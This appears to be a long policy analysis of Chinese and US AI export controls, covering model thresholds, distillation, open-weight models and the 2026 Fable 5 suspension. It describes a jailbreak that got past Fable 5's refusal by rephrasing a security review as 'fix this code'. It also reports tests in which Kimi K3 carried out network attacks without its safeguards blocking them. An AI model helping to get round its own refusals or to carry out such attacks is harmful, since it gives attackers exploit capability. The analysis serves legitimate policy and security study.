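| Large models that meet any one of three thresholds | Restricted |

The entry on core data, which Global Times translates as "national key sensitive data", applies regardless of a model's capability. A small model trained on such data could be prohibited, while a much stronger one trained on public text would at most need a license. This makes sense if officials worry that a model will reveal what it learned in training, since anyone who has the weights can query the model indefinitely.

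The entry on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, sets criteria for both performance and purpose. An agent that helps run a power grid or a weapons program could be prohibited, but a shopping agent with the same abilities would not meet the description. A developer can usually tell what it built an agent for, but a general agent that a ministry and thousands of ordinary businesses all use is harder to classify because the developer must decide what its main use is.

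The two hacking entries cover abilities like those that alarmed American officials about Mythos 5. The draft would require a license to export technology that finds software flaws and would prohibit exporting technology that writes malicious code. The distinction is reasonable, because defenders also need to find flaws in their own systems. The ministry said it was controlling malicious code because of attacks on infrastructure, defense and government systems, and it also mentioned the risk that non-state groups would obtain such code.

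However, a frontier model may be able to do both things even if its developer designed it for neither. If the prohibited entry covers any model that can write malicious code, it could include many models that are meant only to be restricted. If it covers only specialized tools, a general model with the same abilities could be exported under a license or, below the thresholds, perhaps without one.

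### The three thresholds for large models

Most of the proposed entries contain specific technical criteria, according to the ministry. The technology of a large model would be restricted if the model meets at least one of these three:

- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same number as in the withdrawn US entry for model weights.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) put this threshold at the top of its report.
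- It is in the world's top ten, by ranking or by use.

The first two can give very different results. Suppose a Chinese developer trains a model with 2.1 trillion parameters on 30 trillion tokens, and the model uses only 50 billion of its parameters for each token. By the formula in the US entry, the training takes:

6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a tenth of the compute threshold. The developer would have to train the same model on about 333 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶. But the model has more than 2 trillion parameters in total, so it would need a license anyway.

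The table compares it with three other hypothetical models. The comparison assumes that Chinese officials would count operations as BIS does and would count all of a model's parameters, including those inactive for a given token.

| Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | World rank | Restricted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 15th | Yes, by parameters |
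| 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10²⁴ | 15th | No |
| 400 billion | 400 billion | 45 trillion | 1.08 × 10²⁶ | 15th | Yes, by operations |
| 300 billion | 30 billion | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 8th | Yes, by rank |

The parameter threshold covers very large models that fall below the compute threshold, and it is easier to check. Anyone with a copy of the weights can count the parameters, but officials mostly have to rely on the developer's records to find out how many operations went into training.

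It is also easy to avoid. The first two models in the table took the same computing power to train and would probably have similar abilities, but only the larger one needs an export license. A developer that expected to license its model to foreign customers could design it with 1.9 trillion parameters. It could also distill a restricted model into a much smaller one, although the smaller model might still be good enough to rank in the world's top ten.

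### Use through an app and deployment abroad

Chinese companies offer their models abroad in many ways, and the ministry's statement explains which of them would count as exporting technology. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it. Applied to a restricted model, the ministry's answers and the exemption for public technology give these results:

| Arrangement | Treatment under the draft |
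|---|---|
| A foreign user reaches the model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not an export of model technology |
| A foreign user runs a lightweight version on their own device | Not an export of model technology |
| The developer runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic license |
| The developer installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | An export that needs an ordinary license, unless another exception applies |
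| The developer publishes the weights for the first time | An export, but eligible for an automatic license |
| The weights are already public | Outside the controls |

The Chinese ministry addressed AI models directly, before any final rule, and explicitly excluded online use. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also reported this exclusion. An accountant in Toronto could therefore use a restricted Chinese model online without anyone needing a license. BIS's opinions on cloud services suggest the same for a model hosted in Virginia, but BIS wrote them for other kinds of software, and Lutnick's letter of June 2026 then required a license for foreign users.

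The ministry's approach would not require a Chinese provider to check its online users' nationality, so it avoids the problem that led Anthropic to shut off two models for everyone. The provider could still suspend an account if it discovered misuse, which it could not do after handing the weights to a customer. The license for a company's own cloud servers is automatic for the same reason, since the developer keeps control of the weights even though they are abroad.

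The exclusion for lightweight versions is less consistent with this logic. A person who runs a model on a phone has a working copy that the developer can't take back. A version that small is often too weak to worry about, which may be the officials' reasoning. But the ministry's explanation contains no size limit, and a compressed version that needs an expensive workstation could retain much more of the original's ability than one made for a phone. The final rule would need to define "lightweight" to keep companies from using the exclusion to export models that officials meant to restrict.

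It is also unclear whether companies may offer prohibited models to foreigners online. The ministry's exclusion refers specifically to restricted models, and the prohibited entry on core data covers models that "provide services". This could mean that a company may not offer such a model to foreigners even through an app. That reading would fit the worry that a model might reveal sensitive training data, since a user could extract the data through questions without having the weights. The other reading is that online use never transfers the technology, so it doesn't matter whether the model is restricted or prohibited. The ministry's general test, whether the technology itself leaves China, favors this second reading.

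### Models that are already public

The controls would not cover technology that has entered the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. A foreign company that has already downloaded an open Chinese model would not need a license to keep using it, nor would anyone who downloads the same weights later. Caixin confirms that this exemption covers previously released models, even those above the parameter threshold.

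For future releases, the first publication of a restricted model's weights would count as an export and require a license. The ministry says that these licenses will be automatic and that companies will "basically" be able to export as soon as they file. Developers would therefore have to notify the Chinese government before releasing a restricted model. US export rules currently require no such notice.

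Advance notice could be useful, but the license might also restrict releases. If an automatic license only requires correct paperwork, officials could not block a release because the model was too capable. But if they may take an application out of the automatic process, they could delay or refuse the models they care about most. The word "basically" allows for this possibility, and DeepSeek's registration does not show whether officials will have this power, because the licensing system has not started.

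As under the AI Diffusion Rule, a developer would find it easier to publish a new restricted model to the whole world than to install it on one Brazilian bank's servers. The ministry says it is lenient because it wants to support open-source development and international cooperation. That goal is legitimate, but the leniency makes the control a poor way to keep the technology from a determined foreign buyer. The control would most affect companies that sell private copies of their best models.

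### The draft as a rule

The draft has advantages over the June letter to Anthropic. The criteria apply to every Chinese developer, and the ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, then invited comments from everyone else. It also promises to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) described the restrictions as more clearly defined than those Chinese companies had faced before.

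The top-ten threshold is much less predictable than the other two, because a model's status depends on what other developers do. Suppose a company in Hangzhou signs a contract in March to install its model, then ranked twelfth in the world, for a customer in Jakarta. By May, the developers of two higher-ranked models have withdrawn them, and the Hangzhou model is tenth. Its abilities have not changed, but the company now needs a license to complete the contract. The requirement could end in June if other developers release a few stronger models.

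Rankings also differ. A model may rank third in programming and twentieth in answering medical questions, so officials would need to name a ranking or a way of combining several. Measuring use is a problem too, because a cheap, mediocre model inside a popular app could have more users than a far more capable one that only engineers pay for. Under this part of the test, a company might need a license to deploy its model abroad simply because its app had become popular there.

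Still, a good argument for a relative threshold is that, unlike a fixed number of operations or parameters, it does not become outdated, because the top ten always consists of current models. The test could also relax without any action by officials, since no Chinese model would be restricted on this ground if foreign developers took all ten places. That is sensible if the purpose is to protect a technological lead, but the eleventh-best model may be just as worrying as the tenth if officials want to prevent dangerous uses. They could remove much of the uncertainty by specifying which ranking applies and the date on which a model's position counts.

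Even with perfect thresholds, a company would know only whether it must apply for a license, not whether officials would approve it. CSET points out that other laws and regulations, not the catalogue, govern how officials review restricted exports. Leonhard Xu, a consultant at Sinolytics, said that in most cases an export control does not amount to a ban, according to China Money Network. Still, a developer has no published capability test to pass, and officials could treat two similar applications differently for diplomatic reasons.

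In the draft, the ministry already promises more favorable treatment for certain exports among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, such as those that help countries build their own AI capacity. The AI Diffusion Rule also favored particular countries, but it named them and listed the security conditions their companies had to meet. The ministry has not yet explained how much easier it would be for a member to get a license, or which security conditions, if any, would apply.

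## Whether restricting foreign access keeps capabilities from adversaries

China's draft would let its developers serve foreigners online and publish their models' weights with only a filing. Someone who loses access to an American model can therefore usually turn to a Chinese one. The value of an American control depends on how much worse the Chinese model is and how long it stays worse.

Whether restricting foreign access works also depends on the adversary. A state that wants to build its own frontier models needs chips, data and years of work, and a control can interfere with each, whereas a criminal group needs only one model good enough for its next attack.

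### How far behind the alternatives are

Several organizations have estimated the lag in months by finding which older US model a newer rival matches. Epoch AI, a research group, combines more than 50 benchmarks into one index of general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* CAISI, the US testing center, assessed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

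| Source | Models compared with the frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| UK AISI | Open-weight models from January to September 2025, on hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models from 2026, on hacking | 4 to 7 months |
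| CAISI, in The Decoder | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |

Estimates of the gap are fairly close, but sources disagree on the trend. CAISI found the gap widening, UK AISI found it narrowing on hacking, and The Decoder cited independent measurements showing it roughly constant. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

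Benchmark scores can make the gap between American and Chinese models look much smaller, because a small difference in average scores can hide a large one on the hardest tasks, which worry governments most. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the best Chinese model only 2.7 percent behind the best American one, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

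### Open-weight and foreign hosted models

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights eleven days later. K3 scored 158 on Epoch's index and Fable 5 scored 163, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the Washington think tank SCSP.

British and American government testers found a much bigger gap between K3 and the leading US models on hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), one test gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code on the target, while K3 turned none. A second test simulated a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average,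 and the leading US models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the US models' safeguards, so the results compare the models' abilities rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not block the attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given initial access. Criminals who target small businesses may therefore already have a capable enough model, and restricting Fable 5 or Mythos 5 would not remove their access to it.

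*Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) attributes the order's short life to the comparable capabilities available elsewhere. That explanation fits the minor flaws in the Amazon report, which an older Kimi model could also find if Anthropic's tests were accurate, but not the most advanced hacking, which no open-weight model could match in June.

Open models are also cheap. UK AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long run of the network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations notes in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on specialized chips, and that American companies make almost all of those chips.

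Sanctioned states use open models as well. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, cites an analysis that found Russian military developers adapting Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese models for use in Ukraine. They run the models on computers with no outside connection, so no provider can cut them off.

US export controls cannot stop adversaries from using open-weight models, because the EAR exclude published weights. American officials have discussed sanctions, and some proposals would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models, according to Lawfare. Either could reduce the use of Chinese models in the United States, but the Russian army can run them without an American host. Beijing could do more by restricting publication. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that China's leaders want both openness and control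 and have not decided how to balance them.

A model hosted by a foreign provider is easier to use than downloaded weights because customers need no chips of their own. But the provider can read their prompts and close their accounts, which gives anyone planning a serious attack a reason to prefer a download. The United States can affect these services only indirectly, for example by controlling the chips they run on.

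### Distillation

Access controls most directly address distillation, because it requires access to an American model. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's report that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges, which Anthropic judged to be distillation attempts. Anthropic later accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million more. SCSP puts the total at no less than 44.8 million exchanges from about 49,000 accounts, but cautions that these figures are Anthropic's allegations, not independent counts.

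The Alibaba figures show why such campaigns are hard to spot. The operators allegedly used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5, averaging about 1,150 exchanges per account, or 26 a day. A busy programmer could easily send that many, so a provider would have to notice that thousands of ordinary-looking accounts were working together.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six Chinese companies and called distillation the "critical core" of their development strategy (SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found increasingly sophisticated distillation methods (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals*, 2026). An earlier Reuters review of more than 80 papers and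 patents found Chinese military researchers training defense systems on answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026).

Distillation replaces only part of the training process, though, and a developer still needs computing power for the rest, according to McGuire. In one experiment from the Reuters review, summarized in Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026), researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University expanded about 5,000 examples from OpenAI's o1 to 10,750 and used them to improve an existing Alibaba model.

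Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's weakness at exploits. One possible reason is that a distiller can copy only the answers a model gives, and American providers block many answers about hacking. If so, the classifiers that protect against direct misuse also make the most dangerous abilities harder to copy.

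A license requirement would add legal penalties to what is already a breach of contract, but it would not make the accounts easier to find. Identity checks and information-sharing among providers would help more in finding them. Once a provider or the government has identified a company behind the accounts, Commerce could put it on the Entity List or require a license to deal with it, without restricting other foreign customers. These measures might also have been more effective than the June order, which lasted 18 days and could hardly have delayed a determined distiller much longer than that.

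### Intermediaries and theft

Many of these accounts reach American providers through what SCSP calls "transfer stations", services that relay requests and hide who sent them. After American developers tightened their rules, Chinese users kept access through proxies, resellers and overseas intermediaries, according to a House committee report described by ASIS International, a security association.

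Lutnick's worldwide restriction addressed this problem, since a reseller in another country was also a foreign person. But it would not have stopped a reseller that used American accounts, unless Anthropic had recognized those accounts. A relay's existence also does not prove that its customers are distilling anything, since some may only want a service that is unavailable where they live.

Companies can also get around the chip controls through third countries. The White House said that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. On November 23, Commerce added seven Southeast Asian entities to the Entity List, including Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* discusses this listing alongside the November rule on remote computing, which also imposed new license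 requirements for five countries with a high risk of diversion. These controls affect the supply of computing power, but a relay that sells access to a model in Virginia can operate without importing chips.

Theft of weights would be the most damaging route, because the thief would immediately have the full model without any external safeguards. It also has the least public evidence. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, include espionage among the ways China may gain from American work, but its contribution is hard to estimate.

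A license requirement by itself does little to prevent theft, because a spy would not apply for a license. The security conditions attached to a license can do more. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required companies to limit how quickly data could leave the servers that held controlled weights abroad. However, those conditions applied to foreign copies, and a thief could still steal the original in the United States. The June order did not require Anthropic to protect its weights any better.

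### Whether denial speeds up foreign rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) raise a more serious objection than the limits on what controls can deny. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, they argue that denying access helps rivals catch up. Chip controls, they say, pushed China to build cheaper, more self-sufficient AI and give it away, and controls on models now give foreign customers reason not to depend on American suppliers.

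Their main figure comes from OpenRouter, a platform that lets developers send requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models had less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026.

These figures show a real change in what some developers use, but they do not establish its cause:

- Almost all of the rise came before June 2026, when the government first restricted access to a model. It cannot be a reaction to that order, although it could be a reaction to chip controls.
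- Chinese models became much better and cheaper over the same period. Developers would probably have used more of them even without any controls.
- OpenRouter's customers are people who want to compare models and prices. A company that buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic does not appear in the figures.
- The 61 percent is a share of usage among the top models, so it may not be directly comparable with the earlier share of all traffic.

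The shift extends beyond one platform. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Fireworks, which hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. But the two figures are from different months, and Fireworks' figure does not separate Chinese models from others.

Graylin and Rosenwasser say the capability gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening chip controls. By SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, the American lead fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The controls were in force throughout, so they cannot easily explain both the fall and the rise. SCSP warns that one cannot tell from benchmark scores how much of China's gain came from its own progress and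 how much from distillation.

There are at least two competing explanations for why China has stayed close. The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that the steady lag reflects the few months it takes to distill an American model and release the result. Kyle Chan, in testimony to a House committee, described real engineering advances at Chinese laboratories, including storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly argues that the controls limited Chinese computing power but developers adapted.

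Some of Graylin and Rosenwasser's own evidence also suggests that denying China American chips is not the main cause of its push for self-sufficiency. When Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying them so that the companies would use domestic chips. The earlier controls may have led Beijing to seek self-sufficiency, but it now pursues that goal even when American chips are for sale, so lifting the controls might not reverse the policy.

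Their argument about customers is stronger. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after Lutnick's letter and advertised that anyone could run it anywhere. The Japanese company Sakana promoted a model "without the risk of export controls." Frontier models take too long to train for the order to have created these products, but it gave their makers a good selling point. A sudden loss of access gives a foreign bank or ministry a sensible reason to keep an alternative ready.

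### The encryption controls of the 1990s

Buyers have turned from American to foreign suppliers before. William Reinsch, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, gives encryption as one of several examples in CSIS' *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*.

For much of the 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market encryption software only if it used short keys (the secret numbers that unlock messages), typically 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. Netscape therefore offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke one of the 40-bit keys in eight days, using computers at his workplace and elsewhere.

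Strong encryption was meanwhile available from other countries. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 foreign products from 35 countries. In January 2000, while court challenges were still under way, the government let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few embargoed or terrorism-supporting states.

Export controls on encryption probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption abroad, because many people used whatever came with their browser. They did much less to stop governments or criminal groups that wanted it from getting it. They also harmed security at home. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could make modern browsers use them.

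Encryption was easier to reproduce than a frontier model is. Its methods were in textbooks, and a few good programmers could turn them into a product. Training a competitor to Mythos takes a great deal of computing power, so foreign suppliers need longer to catch up. The encryption precedent applies most closely to models whose weights are already public, since copying the weights costs almost nothing.

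### Where controls can still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls can then work only "at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is something an adversary needs and few suppliers can provide.

Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate for restriction. McGuire wants to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power because they need it to serve customers and for the parts of training they cannot distill. Rhodium Group estimated how much effect this could have by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms. It modeled a lenient policy that directs Chinese demand to American cloud companies and a strict one that ends smuggling, remote access and H200 sales.

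| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | 2030, if China's chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement of chip controls is projected to make a large difference in 2027. By 2030, the result depends more on China's own chip factories, and if they do well, strict enforcement leaves the United States only slightly further ahead than lenient enforcement. These projections suggest that chip controls delay China's progress but don't determine the long-term outcome. Just Security reaches much the same conclusion about export controls in general.

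Restricting chips is more effective against a state than against a small group. Training the next frontier model, or running the current one for millions of people, requires enormous computing power. A criminal attacking one poorly defended company needs far less, and can rent it from an ordinary cloud provider while staying well below the threshold in the November rule.

A provider can still control services around a model whose weights are public. For example, it can refuse to host the model for a sanctioned customer or to help that customer adapt it. It can also protect its next model, whose weights are not yet public.

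### What a delay is worth

Imperfect controls can still be useful. FDD (2025), a think tank that favors them, argues that they "delay and degrade" an adversary's progress. The case for delay is strongest for hacking, because defenders can use the time to fix flaws before attackers find them.

Delay matters most for open weights because, as UK AISI notes, a developer that has published them can no longer ban users or withdraw the model. Officials can lift an unnecessary restriction a month later, but they cannot undo the release of dangerous weights.

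The institute estimates that defenders have about four to seven months between a hacking ability appearing in a closed model and an open model matching it. Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, so at the usual lag an open model would have matched it between August and November. In the July tests, K3 was still well short of Mythos. The institute cautions that its figures do not predict whether open models will match Mythos's unusually large jump. By December, Moonshot had released a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a general index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

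A delay of a few months is long enough to patch a browser that updates itself, but not always long enough for a hospital to patch old equipment. The delay also helps only if defenders have the stronger model while attackers do not, so a control that denies it to both wastes part of the time gained.

An earlier export control made the mistake of covering information that defenders also need to share. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for creating, delivering and operating "intrusion software", along with the technology for developing it, because they were worried about companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. But a researcher reporting a flaw to a foreign software company may share much the same information as someone helping to build an attack.

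When BIS proposed rules to carry out the agreement in May 2015, it received more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Security companies said they would need licenses to discuss urgent flaws with their own staff abroad. That autumn HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Japan because of legal uncertainty over the new controls. BIS never finalized the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

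In 2017 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement changed their controls on intrusion software to exempt technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. BIS published its own version of the controls in October 2021, nearly eight years after the original agreement, with a license exception for most defensive work. In the meantime, spyware companies kept selling to governments, sometimes with export licenses from their own countries.

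Lutnick's June 12 letter made no exception for defensive work. Anthropic's foreign partners in Project Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos 5 when Fable 5 became publicly available again.

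## Fixed rules or case-by-case decisions

A government can control dangerous AI models by publishing criteria in advance or by judging each model as it appears. China's draft controls set criteria in advance. In June 2026 the United States instead acted case by case, with a letter to Anthropic and a request to OpenAI. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) called the result a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in particular companies, with few published standards.

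### What the June shutdown cost

The harm to ordinary customers is hard to measure. Legion LegalTech told a court that its Canadian developers could not work without the models. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so most businesses had had little time to come to depend on it, and Anthropic's older models kept running.

Security teams had a stronger complaint. About 150 vetted organizations in 15 countries had access to Mythos, and some American teams had already built the two models into their defensive work, according to Gadget Review's *Cybersecurity Experts Revolt Against AI Ban That ‘Helps Attackers More Than Defenders’*. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, reports in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team fixed 271 bugs in one release after the Mythos preview found them. By late May, Anthropic counted 1,596 flaws that had been reported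 to open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. An 18-day pause in finding flaws may therefore have done less harm than it seems, since maintainers already had about 1,500 left to patch. It would have done more harm where teams used the models to write and test the fixes.

The jailbreak that prompted the order was close to ordinary defensive work. Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's paper, described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 to review it for security issues. Fable 5 refused. They then asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its output into scripts that test the patches. Moussouris argues that no developer can remove this ability without making a model worse at repairing software. Her argument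 shows that the restriction had a drawback, but it doesn't show that the ability was harmless, because the same scripts may help an attacker.

In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), security experts warned that developers who feared punishment might remove abilities that defenders rely on. The classifier that Anthropic added to get Fable 5 back online is some evidence of this, because it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

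Allied governments got no notice. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, points out in *The Anthropic episode* that the letter barred people based on their nationality rather than the danger they posed, so it barred a French engineer who protected a hospital but not an American criminal. French politicians who rarely agree, from Jordan Bardella to Jean-Luc Mélenchon, treated the shutdown as proof that France depends too much on American technology. Christakis doubts that Washington was targeting Europe, because officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from Americans too.

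RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* connects the order to a wider push for homegrown AI, including a planned British model backed by BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK. Projects of that size take more than a few days to arrange, so the order did not start them, though it may have strengthened the case for them. The order also undercut the administration's own program to sell complete American AI systems to allies. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, told Axios that the program's strategy was evidently "no longer relevant to decision makers".

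### The case for publishing criteria

Companies can plan around a fixed rule. Ball explains, in a passage reprinted by Willison (2026), that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. If that period lasts four months, an 18-day suspension takes up 15 percent of it. Ball also wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model as strong as Mythos approved.

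Ball has taken a job at OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a commercial interest in the answer. But the limited release of GPT-5.6 supports his point. The law firm Steptoe notes that the list of approved organizations was secret and that nobody could apply to join it. With a published test, a developer could check a model months before launch and strengthen its safeguards or change the launch date. The developer would still face some uncertainty, because someone might find a new jailbreak after release.

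A rule also makes it harder to treat similar models differently. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argues that if hacking ability justified the order, other developers should have received letters too. According to Krikorian, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a simulated multi-step cyberattack ten times each with the Mythos preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos completed it three times and GPT-5.5 twice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officials may have had a good reason to single out Mythos, since they told reporters that only it had passed their threshold, but they never said what the threshold was.

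Political favoritism is a related worry. In the Center for American Progress article, Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuses the Democrats. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but the opportunity exists. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that AI developers can plead their case directly to the president, and that some had given large donations to him or his projects. RUSI adds that without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone, and that a company the government has just labeled a supply chain risk has little leverage.

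Lobbyists influence published rules as well. Publishing a rule makes favoritism visible but doesn't prevent it. The AI Diffusion Rule favored companies from 18 listed places over everyone else. Anyone could read the list, and the governments left off it complained.

The last argument for rules is that case-by-case decisions could discourage honesty about flaws. Anthropic had publicized Mythos's hacking abilities, limited its release and put up with complaints about Fable 5's strict safeguards. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export controls*, an online forum post, argues that the government then singled out the company that had been most open about its own model's dangers. Other developers might decide to look for fewer problems or keep quiet about them.

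Some AI companies have continued to report incidents since June, but Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, considers voluntary reports insufficient and wants mandatory ones. A fixed rule would not by itself remove the incentive to avoid finding or reporting risks. If a high score on a hacking test triggers a license requirement, a developer has a reason not to run the test.

### Whether officials singled out Anthropic

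The suspicion of selective treatment has a factual basis. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and a federal judge later found that designation unlawful. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day" proved the Pentagon was right to break with the company. Rozenshtein mentions reports that officials had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. One official told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in handling the jailbreak had damaged the government's trust, which suggests officials were judging the company as well as the model.

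Senator Mark Warner found the order hard to reconcile with the administration's willingness to weaken other export controls, according to CyberScoop. By July, BIS had not added anyone to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to a count that S&P Global cited. This contrast is only indirect evidence of hostility to Anthropic, because trade negotiations with China could explain the leniency elsewhere.

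There is also good evidence against the suspicion:

- Two weeks after the order, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as an answer to whether the policy was only about Anthropic.
- The administration had let Anthropic offer Mythos to many more organizations that spring.
- By its own account, it asked Anthropic to withdraw the models before it ordered anything.
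- It lifted the controls within three weeks. Officials who mainly wanted to punish the company could have kept them in place.
- Sacks and other allies of the administration deny that the Pentagon dispute played a part.

There is stronger evidence that officials singled out Anthropic in how they intervened than in their decision to intervene. Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties, while OpenAI received a request. *Fables*, a newsletter essay, calls the order "far more heavy-handed" but sees a general principle emerging behind both actions. The companies' conduct may explain part of the difference, since OpenAI agreed to its limit and Amodei, according to officials, did not commit to pulling Fable 5. Anthropic's model was also already public, so officials had less time. Hostility toward the company may still have made them quicker to issue an order. Ball, who knew the administration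 from the inside, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery."

If officials had published a standard, outsiders could at least have checked whether Fable 5 met it and GPT-5.5 did not. As it is, even officials who acted in good faith cannot show that they did.

### The case for discretion

The best argument for discretion is speed. Amazon's finding reached the White House on a Thursday, and Lutnick's letter went out on Friday. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents an export lawyer's case for stopping the release first and settling the technical merits later. Officials can reverse a mistaken suspension in a few weeks, but nobody can undo the break-ins that attackers may carry out while a dangerous model is left running. Few people writing a rule in 2025 would have known to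 cover a model that chains unknown software flaws into working attacks. Christakis, who criticizes the process, concedes that European authorities would also have come under pressure to act on a credible warning.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended this use of export controls in October. He claimed that Anthropic was under controls within two hours of refusing to pull the model back (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

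This argument supports a fast first response, but it does not justify having no criteria. The jailbreak was sudden, but Anthropic had previewed Mythos in April. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts that the administration had also promised to replace that rule. The June letter came 13 months after the administration abandoned it. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser under Biden, blamed a lack of preparation and called the outcome an "opaque, almost vibes-based system".

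Speed also makes errors more likely. Christakis cites a New York Times report that some officials involved later considered the document that caused the alarm misleading, because GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities.

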